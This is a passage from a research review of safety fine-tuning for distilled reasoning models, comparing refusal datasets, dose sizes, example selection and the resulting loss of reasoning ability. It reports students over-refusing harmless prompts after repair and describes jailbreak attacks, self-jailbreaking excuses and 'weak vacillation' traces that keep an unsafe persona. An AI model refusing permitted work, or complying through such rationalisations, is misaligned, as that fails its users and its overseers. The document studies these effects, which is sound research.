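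*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a simpler dataset, DirectRefusal, which contains 1,000 harmful questions and refusals from BeaverTails data, with the same one-sentence trace before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" Training s1.1-32B, the larger relative of s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal reduced its share of harmful responses on BeaverTails from 60.4% to 0.8%. Training it on 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain with the same settings reduced the share only to 30.8%. For LIMO-32B, which came from the same chat model but was trained on different reasoning data, DirectRefusal reduced the share from 29.5% to 1.2%, while SafeChain left it roughly unchanged at 30.5%.

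*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argued that SafeChain works poorly because its traces copy DeepSeek R1's pattern of going straight from understanding a problem to solving it. R1-ACT's traces add a harm check between the two. Each trace restates the request and then states whether it is harmful, in a sentence written by GPT-4o. If the request is harmful, the trace ends with a fixed statement that no further thought is necessary, and the example has no final answer. If it is harmless, the trace goes on to a plan and a full answer. The paper describes 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples, but Xie and colleagues counted 859 and 100 in the dataset they used.

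R1-ACT examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 for STAR-1 and 1,052 for SafeChain. The full R1-ACT set has about 170,000 tokens, and the full SafeChain set has about 42 million. Yet training on R1-ACT reduced R1-7B's average compliance with harmful requests from 79.1% to 17.1%. In the same tests, STAR-1 reduced it to 22.3% and the full SafeChain set to 70.0%. The three datasets ranked in the same order on three other distilled models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

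*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger dataset, ReSA, whose 80,426 examples teach a model to draft a short summary of its intended answer, check the summary against safety policies, and only then reply or refuse. An uncensored model supplied the intended answers to harmful requests, and a second model wrote the safety checks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full set and on random subsets. Its average safety score rose from 49% to 89% with 500 examples and to 94% with all 80,426, and they describe the two results as comparable.

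This comparison is weaker evidence about repair than it first appears. The student was an ordinary chat model, not a distilled one, and it already gave safe responses to 97.4% of plain StrongReject requests. Its low starting average came from three kinds of jailbreak, so the experiment mostly measures how many examples it takes to teach resistance to jailbreaks. The student also trained on the subsets for 15 epochs in smaller batches, but on the full set for only two epochs, so even the 500 examples gave it 7,500 presentations.

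### The ten-example experiment

Xie and colleagues cut the amount of safety data by another factor of about 100. They sampled ten examples each from DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT and trained a separate copy of s1.1-7B on each sample to restore its safety. They updated all of the model's weights for five epochs, gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 5 × 10⁻⁵. The runs on the full datasets used the same settings.

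With ten examples, the average safety score rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%. The table also includes results from the other studies, which used more examples. The safety score is the percentage of safe responses, except in the R1-ACT study, where it is the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not comply with.

| Safety data | Examples | Student | Safety score before | Safety score after | Harmful responses on BeaverTails | Tested by |
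|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 40,000 | R1-7B | 45.4 | 70.6 | – | *STAR-1* |
| SafeChain | 1,000 | R1-7B | 45.4 | 67.1 | – | *STAR-1* |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | R1-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | – | *STAR-1* |
| R1-ACT | 1,000 | R1-7B | 20.9 | 82.9 | – | In and colleagues |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | s1.1-32B | – | – | 60.4 → 0.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| ReSA | 80,426 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49 | 94 | – | Cao, Xu and colleagues |
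| ReSA | 5,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49 | 92 | – | Cao, Xu and colleagues |
| ReSA | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49 | 92 | – | Cao, Xu and colleagues |
| ReSA | 500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49 | 89 | – | Cao, Xu and colleagues |
| ReSA | 100 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49 | 88 | – | Cao, Xu and colleagues |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | s1.1-7B | 38.3 | 99.5 | 55.1 → 1.2 | Xie and colleagues |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | s1.1-7B | 38.3 | 89.3 | 55.1 → 5.7 | Xie and colleagues |
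| STAR-1 | 1,000 | s1.1-7B | 38.3 | 98.4 | 55.1 → 17.1 | Xie and colleagues |
| STAR-1 | 10 | s1.1-7B | 38.3 | 98.2 | 55.1 → 3.1 | Xie and colleagues |
| R1-ACT | 959 | s1.1-7B | 38.3 | 98.4 | 55.1 → 40.0 | Xie and colleagues |
| R1-ACT | 10 | s1.1-7B | 38.3 | 88.4 | 55.1 → 28.8 | Xie and colleagues |

Only rows from the same study are comparable, because the models, judges and test sets differ between studies. The choice of judge alone can change the results. Before any repair, *STAR-1* reports that R1-7B gave safe responses to 50.0% of WildJailbreak prompts, but In and colleagues found that it complied with 86.0% of the prompts in their sample. *STAR-1* used Llama Guard to judge whether a response was safe, while In and colleagues used a chat model to judge whether it followed the instruction.

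Within each study, the first examples have by far the largest effect. Ten STAR-1 examples did as well as 1,000 on the average safety score, and ten from either of the other datasets achieved more than 80% of the full improvement. There are no safety results for between ten and about 1,000 examples, so it is unclear where the improvement levels off. Each ten-example result also comes from a single sample, and another sample might have done better or worse.

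More data sometimes made a student less safe. On BeaverTails, the student gave harmful responses to 3.1% of requests after training on ten STAR-1 examples, but to 17.1% after 1,000. With R1-ACT, the rate was 28.8% after ten examples and 40.0% after 959. The small samples may have taught the student to refuse almost anything, which would lower its rate of harmful responses. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, while the full set includes 100 harmless ones with helpful answers. The full STAR-1 set brought the rate close to the 18.6% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model that became s1.1-7B through distillation.

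### Whether small doses reveal latent knowledge

Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training may mainly activate knowledge the model already has. Earlier work by In and colleagues made the same argument, with more direct evidence because it does not depend on retraining. They asked R1-7B, R1-8B and two chat models whether each of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak had harmful intent. In a second test, they compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "benign" and "harmful" at the end of an unfinished assessment. The distilled models did about as well as the chat models on both tests. Because half of the prompts were harmless, a model could not pass by calling everything unsafe, as it could in Yong and Bach's classification test.

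Changing the prompt also made the distilled models safer. In and colleagues added an instruction to decide whether a request was harmful before responding, and average compliance on StrongReject and WildJailbreak fell from 80.2% to 54.6% in R1-7B and from 82.7% to 51.0% in R1-8B. Both models became safer than the versions trained on SafeChain, without any change to their weights.

Jiang and colleagues used an even simpler method. They began R1-7B's response with an empty reasoning trace, so that it had to answer immediately. Its share of safe responses rose from 36.4% to 99.7% on the plain requests in StrongReject and from 49.6% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak. R1-7B could evidently refuse before any repair, as expected under both suppression and format shift. But because it started from a base model, it may have learned to refuse from DeepSeek's distillation data rather than from earlier safety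 training.

These tests make it likely that distilled models can still recognize many harmful requests. The success of ten examples is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because several other processes could produce the same curve.

One possibility is that the student learns a simple habit of refusing. Every DirectRefusal example has the same trace and ends in a refusal, so the student can fit the data by writing that trace and refusing any request, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Xie and colleagues found signs of this in responses to harmless prompts, where the students relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety data and refused many of the prompts.

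Compared with the original chat model, the repaired students also seem to have learned a new behavior more than recovered the old one. The chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an average safety score of 82.8%, lower than any of the three students trained on ten examples. The difference comes mostly from WildJailbreak, where the chat model scored 56.8% and the students scored between 85.6% and 98.4%. On the plain requests in StrongReject, two of the three students scored below the chat model's 94.6%. The student trained on ten R1-ACT examples was safe on 96.8% of the jailbreaks but only 75.4% of the plain requests. If ten examples had simply reactivated the old behavior, this student should have done worse on jailbreaks than on plain requests, as the chat model did.

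A model trained on more safety data can still respond unsafely when a request's harmful purpose is not stated directly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests a version of R1-7B trained on STAR-1. The model responded safely to all of the directly stated harmful requests, but 45% of its responses were unsafe when it had to piece together the harmful purpose from fragments of text. It may have learned to refuse only requests that look harmful, or it may have failed to work out what the fragments meant.

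### A case that looks more like restoration

The best evidence that a very small amount of safety data can restore a model's old behavior comes from ordinary fine-tuning, without reasoning traces. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged the safety of several chat models, then repaired it by training them on one example, shown ten times. In the example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and receives a two-sentence refusal. The table gives attack success rates in percent for models first trained on 100 harmful questions and answers.

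| Chat model | Original | After harmful training | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The same example returned each model to roughly its own starting level of compliance. A general habit of refusing would probably have brought all three close to zero. One refusal contains no information about how often Mistral used to comply, so that information must have survived in the weights. Mistral and Qwen also kept almost all of what they had learned from harmless tasks. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy was 80.9% before the repair and 80.7% after it.

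The researchers did not pick the example at random. They searched 256 refusals for one that would make the repaired model match the original on harmful requests and the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks. Apart from a penalty term that stabilizes the search, the quantity they minimized was:

mismatch = KL(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(fine-tuned ‖ repaired) on ordinary tasks

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible responses. The search therefore favored an example that would restore the original behavior, while Xie and colleagues sampled their examples without such a search.

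Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation for why so few safety examples are needed. They examined the safety gradient, the change in weights that reduces the model's error on safety examples, and found that a few directions account for most of it. These directions are nearly opposite to the changes that harmful training makes, so a small step along them can undo much of the damage. Training on long reasoning traces may change a model in other ways, so the explanation may not apply to distilled models.

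### How far each run moves the student

The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much a training run changes a model. Xie and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update so that a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move in total.

In the original STAR-1 experiments, about 40 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ limit the change in each weight to about 0.0004, assuming a similar optimizer. The ten-example runs used a learning rate five times as high. They had five updates if all ten examples fit in one batch, or 50 if the student trained on one example at a time, so the limit is between 0.00025 and 0.0025. A student trained on ten examples could therefore have changed about as much as one trained on 1,000, or several times more. The estimate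 ignores the direction of the updates and the fact that the learning rate gradually fell, but it shows that training on fewer examples does not necessarily change a model less.

In another run in the same paper, Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing and freezing the model's weights and training a small set of added ones. They trained on the full dataset for 15 epochs, or about 15,000 examples counting repeats. The trained model scored exactly the same as the untouched model on all three tests in the safety average (28.0%, 38.0% and 48.8%). Its GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores were also identical, and the remaining results differed by only a few points.

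This run may barely have trained the student, so it is not good evidence that 1,000 examples can fail where ten succeed. The QLoRA settings alone do not explain the result, because the average safety score reached 98.7% when the researchers had s1.1-7B rewrite the same examples in its own words and repeated the run. In and colleagues also used nearly the same settings to repair their models with R1-ACT. The first run or its evaluation may have been faulty, or the student may have responded unusually weakly to the original wording.

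## Which safety examples work

The number of safety examples predicts little by itself, since SafeChain's 40,000 examples improved R1-7B's safety less than STAR-1's 1,000 did. But the two datasets differ in their requests, traces and answers, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026) used one pool of harmful requests and varied only the responses.

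### Six ways to answer the same requests

The researchers combined 200 harmful questions with 20 handwritten jailbreak templates to make 4,000 prompts. They then collected six kinds of response:

- **R1's own traces:** DeepSeek R1 answered without special instructions.
- **Risk-aware traces:** R1 answered under a prompt from an earlier project, RealSafe, which tells it to look for legal and ethical risks.
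- **Improved traces:** R1 answered under a stricter prompt, which tells it to refuse harmful requests immediately and not to look for another way to fulfill them, even as fiction.
- **Short traces:** GPT-4o wrote a brief trace about the safety of the request, then refused.
- **Template traces:** GPT-4o checked the request against eight fixed categories of harm, then refused.
- **No reasoning:** An empty trace preceded the same one-sentence refusal every time.

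The researchers removed unsafe responses with a classifier that reads both the trace and the answer. They sampled 1,000 examples of each kind from the rest and added 100 harmless questions with R1's answers to limit over-refusal. They trained four models on each set: R1-7B, R1-8B, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model (R1-32B) and Qwen3-14B.

The test used 50 harmful requests in three forms: plain, reworded to be persuasive, and revised repeatedly by an attacking model with access to the student's replies. The table gives the average attack success rate across the three forms, in percent.

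| Safety examples | Average length (tokens) | R1-7B | R1-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| R1's own traces | 566 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| Risk-aware traces | 435 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 7.3 |
| Improved traces | 397 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Short traces | 155 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Template traces | 176 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
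| No reasoning | 17 | 63.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 |

With the same number of examples, R1-7B ended anywhere from 4.0% to 63.3%. Longer reasoning did not help, since short and template traces worked about as well as improved traces more than twice their length.

The model that writes the examples also matters, though less. R1-7B's attack success rate was 6.7% when R1 wrote the improved traces and 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them. With short traces, the rate was 7.3% when GPT-4o wrote them and 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Improved traces from either R1 or Gemini still did much better than traces written without special instructions.

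Zhang, Loye and colleagues also ran their tests on versions of R1-7B that other groups had repaired. The STAR-1 version gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests but to 42% of the repeatedly revised ones, and averaged 18.7% across the tests. A version trained on 15,000 RealSafe examples averaged 3.3%, somewhat lower than the 6.7% from 1,000 improved traces. Part of STAR-1's weakness may come from its training on plain requests, while the improved traces respond to jailbreak prompts.

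### How a safe trace can teach unsafe behavior

R1's own traces worked poorly even though the classifier had approved all of them. To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model check the traces for five faults:

- The trace does not recognize that the request is harmful.
- It wavers over whether to grant the harmful request.
- It rejects the harmful request but considers going along with the harmless framing around it.
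- It adds harmful details while explaining the problem.
- It reaches a conclusion that the final answer contradicts.

The researchers call wavering over harmless framing "weak vacillation". For example, the model may rule out giving bomb instructions in its trace but consider keeping the persona or story the user asked for. Such a response contains nothing dangerous, so it passes the classifier. Filtering made most of the other faults much rarer but raised the share of traces with weak vacillation from 33% to 66%.

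The researchers then trained R1-7B on three sets of 250 examples. One was a sample of the filtered data, one excluded four of the five faults but allowed weak vacillation, and one excluded all five. Removing the first four faults did not improve safety. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. The sets were the same size, so the difference came from the content of the examples. However, this result is for only one student. The cleanest set may also have differed in other ways, such as the requests it covered, because only 6.6% of R1's original responses had none of the faults.

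Traces with weak vacillation contain a correct judgment that the request is harmful and a decision not to grant it, so a student that had forgotten which requests are harmful should learn a good deal from them. Their poor results suggest that R1-7B needed practice in refusing firmly more than it needed information about harm, which fits the increased-compliance explanation better than the erasure explanation. These traces also show the student how to keep looking for a part of the request it can grant, which resembles the excuses Yong and Bach found in self-jailbreaking.

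Short, template and improved traces share a simple structure, in which the model identifies the request, checks it against a policy and refuses. In the improved traces, the model also considers other interpretations, such as that the user is merely curious, but these rarely change the conclusion. That may explain why the extra length added so little.

### Refusals without reasoning

The examples with no reasoning directly test format shift, because they teach a student to refuse without using its new format. After training on 1,000 of them, R1-7B answered 62% of the plain requests harmfully, compared with 60% before. The training did have an effect, since R1-7B refused 10.0% of harmless requests, up from 0.8%. The researchers observed that students trained this way leave the trace empty when they recognize harm. Otherwise, they write a normal trace and may answer. R1-7B seems to have learned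 a separate way of refusing that left its behavior after a full trace unchanged, as format shift would predict.

But the same examples cut Qwen3-14B's attack success rate from 60.0% to 1.3%, the best result for that model. The format-shift explanation therefore does not hold for all reasoning models. Qwen3-14B may have been easier to repair because it already refused 96% of the plain requests and needed only to resist jailbreaks. It could also already answer without a reasoning trace, so a refusal after an empty trace was not a new format for it.

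Even R1-7B learned from safe answers without reasoning when Jiang and colleagues trained it on answers from GPT-3.5. An earlier version of the six-response study, *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), mixed 1,000 safety examples with 4,000 mathematics problems. Refusals without reasoning worked well in that mixture for three of the four models tested.

The later version may have failed because the refusals made up so little of the text. At 17 tokens each, 1,000 refusals contain about 17,000 tokens, while the 100 harmless answers contain about 143,000. If every token counted equally in training, the refusals supplied only about a tenth of what the student learned from. But the 4,000 mathematics solutions in the earlier mixture would have diluted the refusals even more, and that mixture worked, so dilution alone cannot explain the difference. The result seems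 to depend on the student and the rest of the training as well as on the examples.

### Set size and learning rate

Zhang, Loye and colleagues also trained R1-7B on sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. With every kind of trace they tested, 1,000 examples reduced attack success much more than 100 did. They say about 1,000 is enough for strong safety.

The two experiments used very different learning rates, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that ten examples repaired s1.1-7B. Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared four rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ and got the best balance of safety and reasoning at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The lowest rate left the student much less safe, and the two highest rates harmed both safety and reasoning. The ten-example runs used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the best rate in this comparison.

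The number of updates changed along with the number of examples. The researchers trained in batches of 48, so 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones make 23 updates per epoch. If they used the same 100 harmless examples in the smallest run, its 200 examples made only five updates per epoch. The student with 100 safety examples would then have trained about a fifth as much, so part of its weaker result could come from too little training rather than too little variety. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to repeat the 100 examples until the number of updates matched.

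The kind of example also affects how much training a student needs. The 2025 version compared three learning rates and one, three or five epochs. Short and template traces took effect with a low rate and few epochs, while improved traces needed a higher rate or more epochs. A comparison at a single setting can therefore favor one kind of example.

### Refusals compared with other safe answers

Studies of ordinary fine-tuning, without reasoning traces, have compared different choices of safety examples over a wider range of quantities. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 general instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 examples from an existing safety set.

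The researchers sorted that set into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time, with ten random draws. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

Their most reliable selection rule used only such refusals and balanced them across categories of harm. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for this rule and for random choice on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks. Without safety data, the rate was about 58%.

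| Safety examples | Share of mixture | Random choice | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 350 | 1.7% | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Selection helped most at around 100 to 150 examples, where it lowered the rate by about 7 points. By 350 examples, the difference was less than a point and within the variation between draws. A set of 150 balanced refusals worked about as well as 200 random ones.

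The curve also offers some evidence on whether the number or the share of safety examples matters more. Fifty examples barely helped here, but fifty nearly restored refusal in s1.1-7B, where they made up 4.8% of a much smaller mixture. When Pham and colleagues reached the same share with 1,000 examples, attack success fell to a similarly low level. This is what one would expect if the share matters more than the number, but it is only suggestive because the students, training data and tests all differ.

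The starting model matters too. Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and scored harm from 0 to 4. After training with 100 random safety examples, Llama 3 scored 1.80, while its chat version scored 0.83.

### Examples that the student currently fails

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed choosing requests that the student does not yet refuse. To test this, they divided harmful requests from Aegis, a public safety dataset, into those a chat model already refused and those it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so the two groups differed only in their requests. In all three chat models, training on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to lower attack success than training on those it had refused.

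The full method measures how far the student's own answer falls short of the safe one. The researchers averaged the student's activations over 100 refusals of harmful requests and over 100 harmful answers, which gave two reference points at each layer. They then scored any request and response by comparing the activation at the last token with both points:

refusal score = average over layers of [cos(h, refusal point) − cos(h, compliance point)]

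gap = refusal score of the safe response − refusal score of the student's own response

Here h is the activation, and cos is cosine similarity. A large gap means the example shows a clear refusal where the student would have complied. DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests and selects those with the largest gaps.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per run. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks.

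| Safety data | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than no safety data did. One likely reason is that many of its responses are not refusals. The paper shows a low-ranked example in which someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food, and the supposedly safe response starts to explain. Pham and colleagues similarly found that, at every dose, harmful BeaverTails requests with newly written refusals reduced attack success more than random pairs that the dataset labels safe.

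Most of DataRx's advantage over random choice on BeaverTails comes from using only refusals. For Llama 3, the balanced-refusal rule lowered attack success from 59.2% to 27.9%, and DataRx lowered it to 13.7%. The choice of dataset could matter even more than the selection rule, because random examples from Aegis protected Llama 3 and Mistral better than the best selection from BeaverTails.

The task data also changed the result. With the same share of random BeaverTails examples, Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 79.2% after training on a commonsense reasoning task but only 13.8% after training on translation.

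*DataRx* also varied the share of safety data during fine-tuning on GSM8K. Adding more random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised attack success again. *DataRx* suggests that the models may overfit to the limited range of risks in the selected examples.

A student learns little from examples it already answers correctly, because its error on them is small. Examples it fails produce larger updates, whether it has forgotten the rule or stopped following it. The benefit of training on failed examples therefore does not prove that the student lacks knowledge about those requests.

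### When a teacher's refusals make students less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tested a much larger amount of safety data. They trained three chat models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, without reasoning traces. They then evaluated the models on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. The teacher, o1-mini, answered only 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts unsafely.

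All three students gave unsafe answers more often after training, although the increase for Llama was not statistically significant across repeated runs. The researchers suspected that the increase came from answers in the training data that are safe but close to harmful material, such as discussions of controversial history or careful replies within an unsafe role-play. A judge model classed 33.1% of the teacher's answers as boundary cases of this kind and 57.2% as simple refusals. The researchers then trained new copies of the students on only the simple refusals. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

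| Student | Before training | All teacher answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three students were safer when more than 40% of the data was removed than when they trained on all of it, and two became safer than they had been at the start. As with weak vacillation, a classifier can reasonably label each boundary answer safe, but training on many of them weakens refusal.

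The boundary answers were only part of the problem, since even simple refusals left Gemma less safe than before. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning also made the students forget some of their earlier training. Part of Qwen3-8B's increase in unsafe answers may have come from its improved coherence in Swahili. Most of its original Swahili answers were unintelligible or irrelevant. After training, its answers were more coherent, and more of them were unsafe.

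### Choosing examples by the refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* selects examples by a signal inside reasoning models. The researchers trained a probe to estimate, from the activation at any token, how likely the model is to refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(W·h + b)

Here h is the activation, W and b are the probe's learned values, and σ converts the result to a probability. The probe learned from 256 examples of refusals and ordinary answers and was more than 95% accurate on new examples.

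In models that often comply with harmful requests, this refusal score rises as the model reads the request and reasons about it, levels off, and then drops sharply at the end of the trace. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. In safer reasoning models, the score levels off at a similar height but drops little or not at all.

The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10% without any training. This is stronger evidence for suppression than the probe alone, because the probe's training examples paired refusals with harmful requests and ordinary answers with harmless conversations. A high score might therefore partly reflect a harmful topic instead of a tendency to refuse.

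To select training data, the researchers gave each example a misalignment score:

misalignment = highest refusal score during the trace − refusal score just before the answer

The experiment compared the 700 highest-scoring examples from 40,000 in the WildJailbreak training set with the full set and with examples selected by two other filters. One filter found unsafe cases by keywords, and the other used a safety classifier. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

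| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, R1-8B | JailbreakBench, R1-7B | WildJailbreak, R1-8B | WildJailbreak, R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword filter | About 21,600 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Classifier filter | About 5,600 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest refusal cliff | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

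The 700 examples produced most of the improvement, though the full set was 2 to 5 points better on every test. The comparison did not include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it cannot show how much the selection method contributed. Random examples might have worked nearly as well, as they did with SafeChain, and results from Pham and colleagues suggest that selection matters less once there are several hundred examples.

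### What a dose curve measures

A curve drawn from one dataset depends on that dataset as well as the student. R1-7B remained unsafe in many tests even after training on 40,000 SafeChain examples, but 1,000 examples with template traces nearly eliminated harmful answers from the same model in a different set of tests. The poor SafeChain result therefore cannot be evidence that the model's safety was erased, even though that result alone would suggest an almost complete loss.

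If a small set of examples restores refusal, the student needs no more than that amount under those training conditions. If a large set fails, the student may not need more data, because the examples may be unsuitable, the learning rate may be wrong, or the rest of the training mixture may counteract them. To argue that a student needs many examples, researchers would have to show that small samples from several good datasets all fail, even when repeated enough for the student to learn from them.

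## The cost in reasoning ability

Training a student model to refuse harmful requests again can undo much of the reasoning ability it gained from distillation. Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax in March 2025, after training three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples each. They updated all the weights for five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and included no reasoning examples. SafeChain had reported that safety training could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues wanted to check this. The table gives accuracy in percent for s1.1-32B.

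| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before distillation | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the student then scored lower on all three tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered scores much less but also restored much less safety.

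DirectRefusal lowered the other two models' GPQA scores by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points but lowered the score of DeepSeek's distilled model by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggested that the DeepSeek model lost little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain traces, so they resembled its own writing. But SafeChain also did little to improve that model's safety, so it may have changed the model less. Much of the later work tests Huang and colleagues' explanation.

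The size of the loss in reasoning ability is uncertain even for a single training recipe. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with nearly the same settings, its GPQA score again fell to about 35%, but its MATH500 score fell only to 74.4%, compared with 48.8% in the earlier experiment.

### How the cost changes with the dose

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number rose. They then kept the number at 600 and had the student rewrite a growing share of the examples in its own words before training. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all of them rewritten.

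The last run of the first series and the first run of the second both use 600 unchanged examples, so their results should match, but one gives 16.4% and the other 29.0%. The paper does not explain the difference. Both numbers probably come from MATH500, which the researchers used to measure how far the student's responses had shifted. Training on the full rewritten set gave 65.6% on that test, close to the 66.4% here, but an average of only 48.7% across four benchmarks. If both do come from MATH500, the two runs may have used different samples of 600 examples. The 12.6-point gap is too large to blame on the test alone, so each point on the curve is a rough estimate, though the 40-point fall is far larger than the gap.

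On this reading, 100 examples lowered the student's MATH500 score from 81.4% to 56.6%, and the full 1,000 lowered it to 10.2%. We don't know how much ten examples, the smallest effective number, reduce reasoning ability, because the main results for ten cover only safety and over-refusal.

Training on more safety data does not always harm reasoning more. In *STAR-1*, R1-7B averaged 60.4% on five reasoning benchmarks before safety training, 60.6% after 1,000 SafeChain examples and 59.7% after 40,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 44.2% to 41.3% after 1,000 examples and 40.0% after 40,000, so 1,000 examples were enough to cause most of the drop. Repeating the same examples also seems to harm reasoning. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained on SafeChain for only one epoch because longer training substantially reduced reasoning ability.

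### Letting the student rewrite the examples

The rewriting method is called distribution-grounded refinement, or DGR. The student rewrites the original reasoning trace in its own words, then does the same for the answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, a filter replaces it with the original text. The student then trains on the result as usual.

The table shows the accuracy in percent of s1.1-7B after training on each full dataset, with either the original or the rewritten text. Before safety training, the model scored 81.4% on MATH500, 81.0% on GSM8K and 57.8% on average across four benchmarks.

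| Dataset | MATH500, original | MATH500, rewritten | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, rewritten | Average, original | Average, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 10.2 | 65.6 | 26.6 | 71.1 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 20.0 | 59.0 | 35.2 | 60.0 | 21.1 | 42.3 |

Average safety scores stayed between 96.3% and 98.4% with the rewritten data. The larger s1.1-32B showed the same pattern. Its average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 60.1% after training on the rewritten ones.

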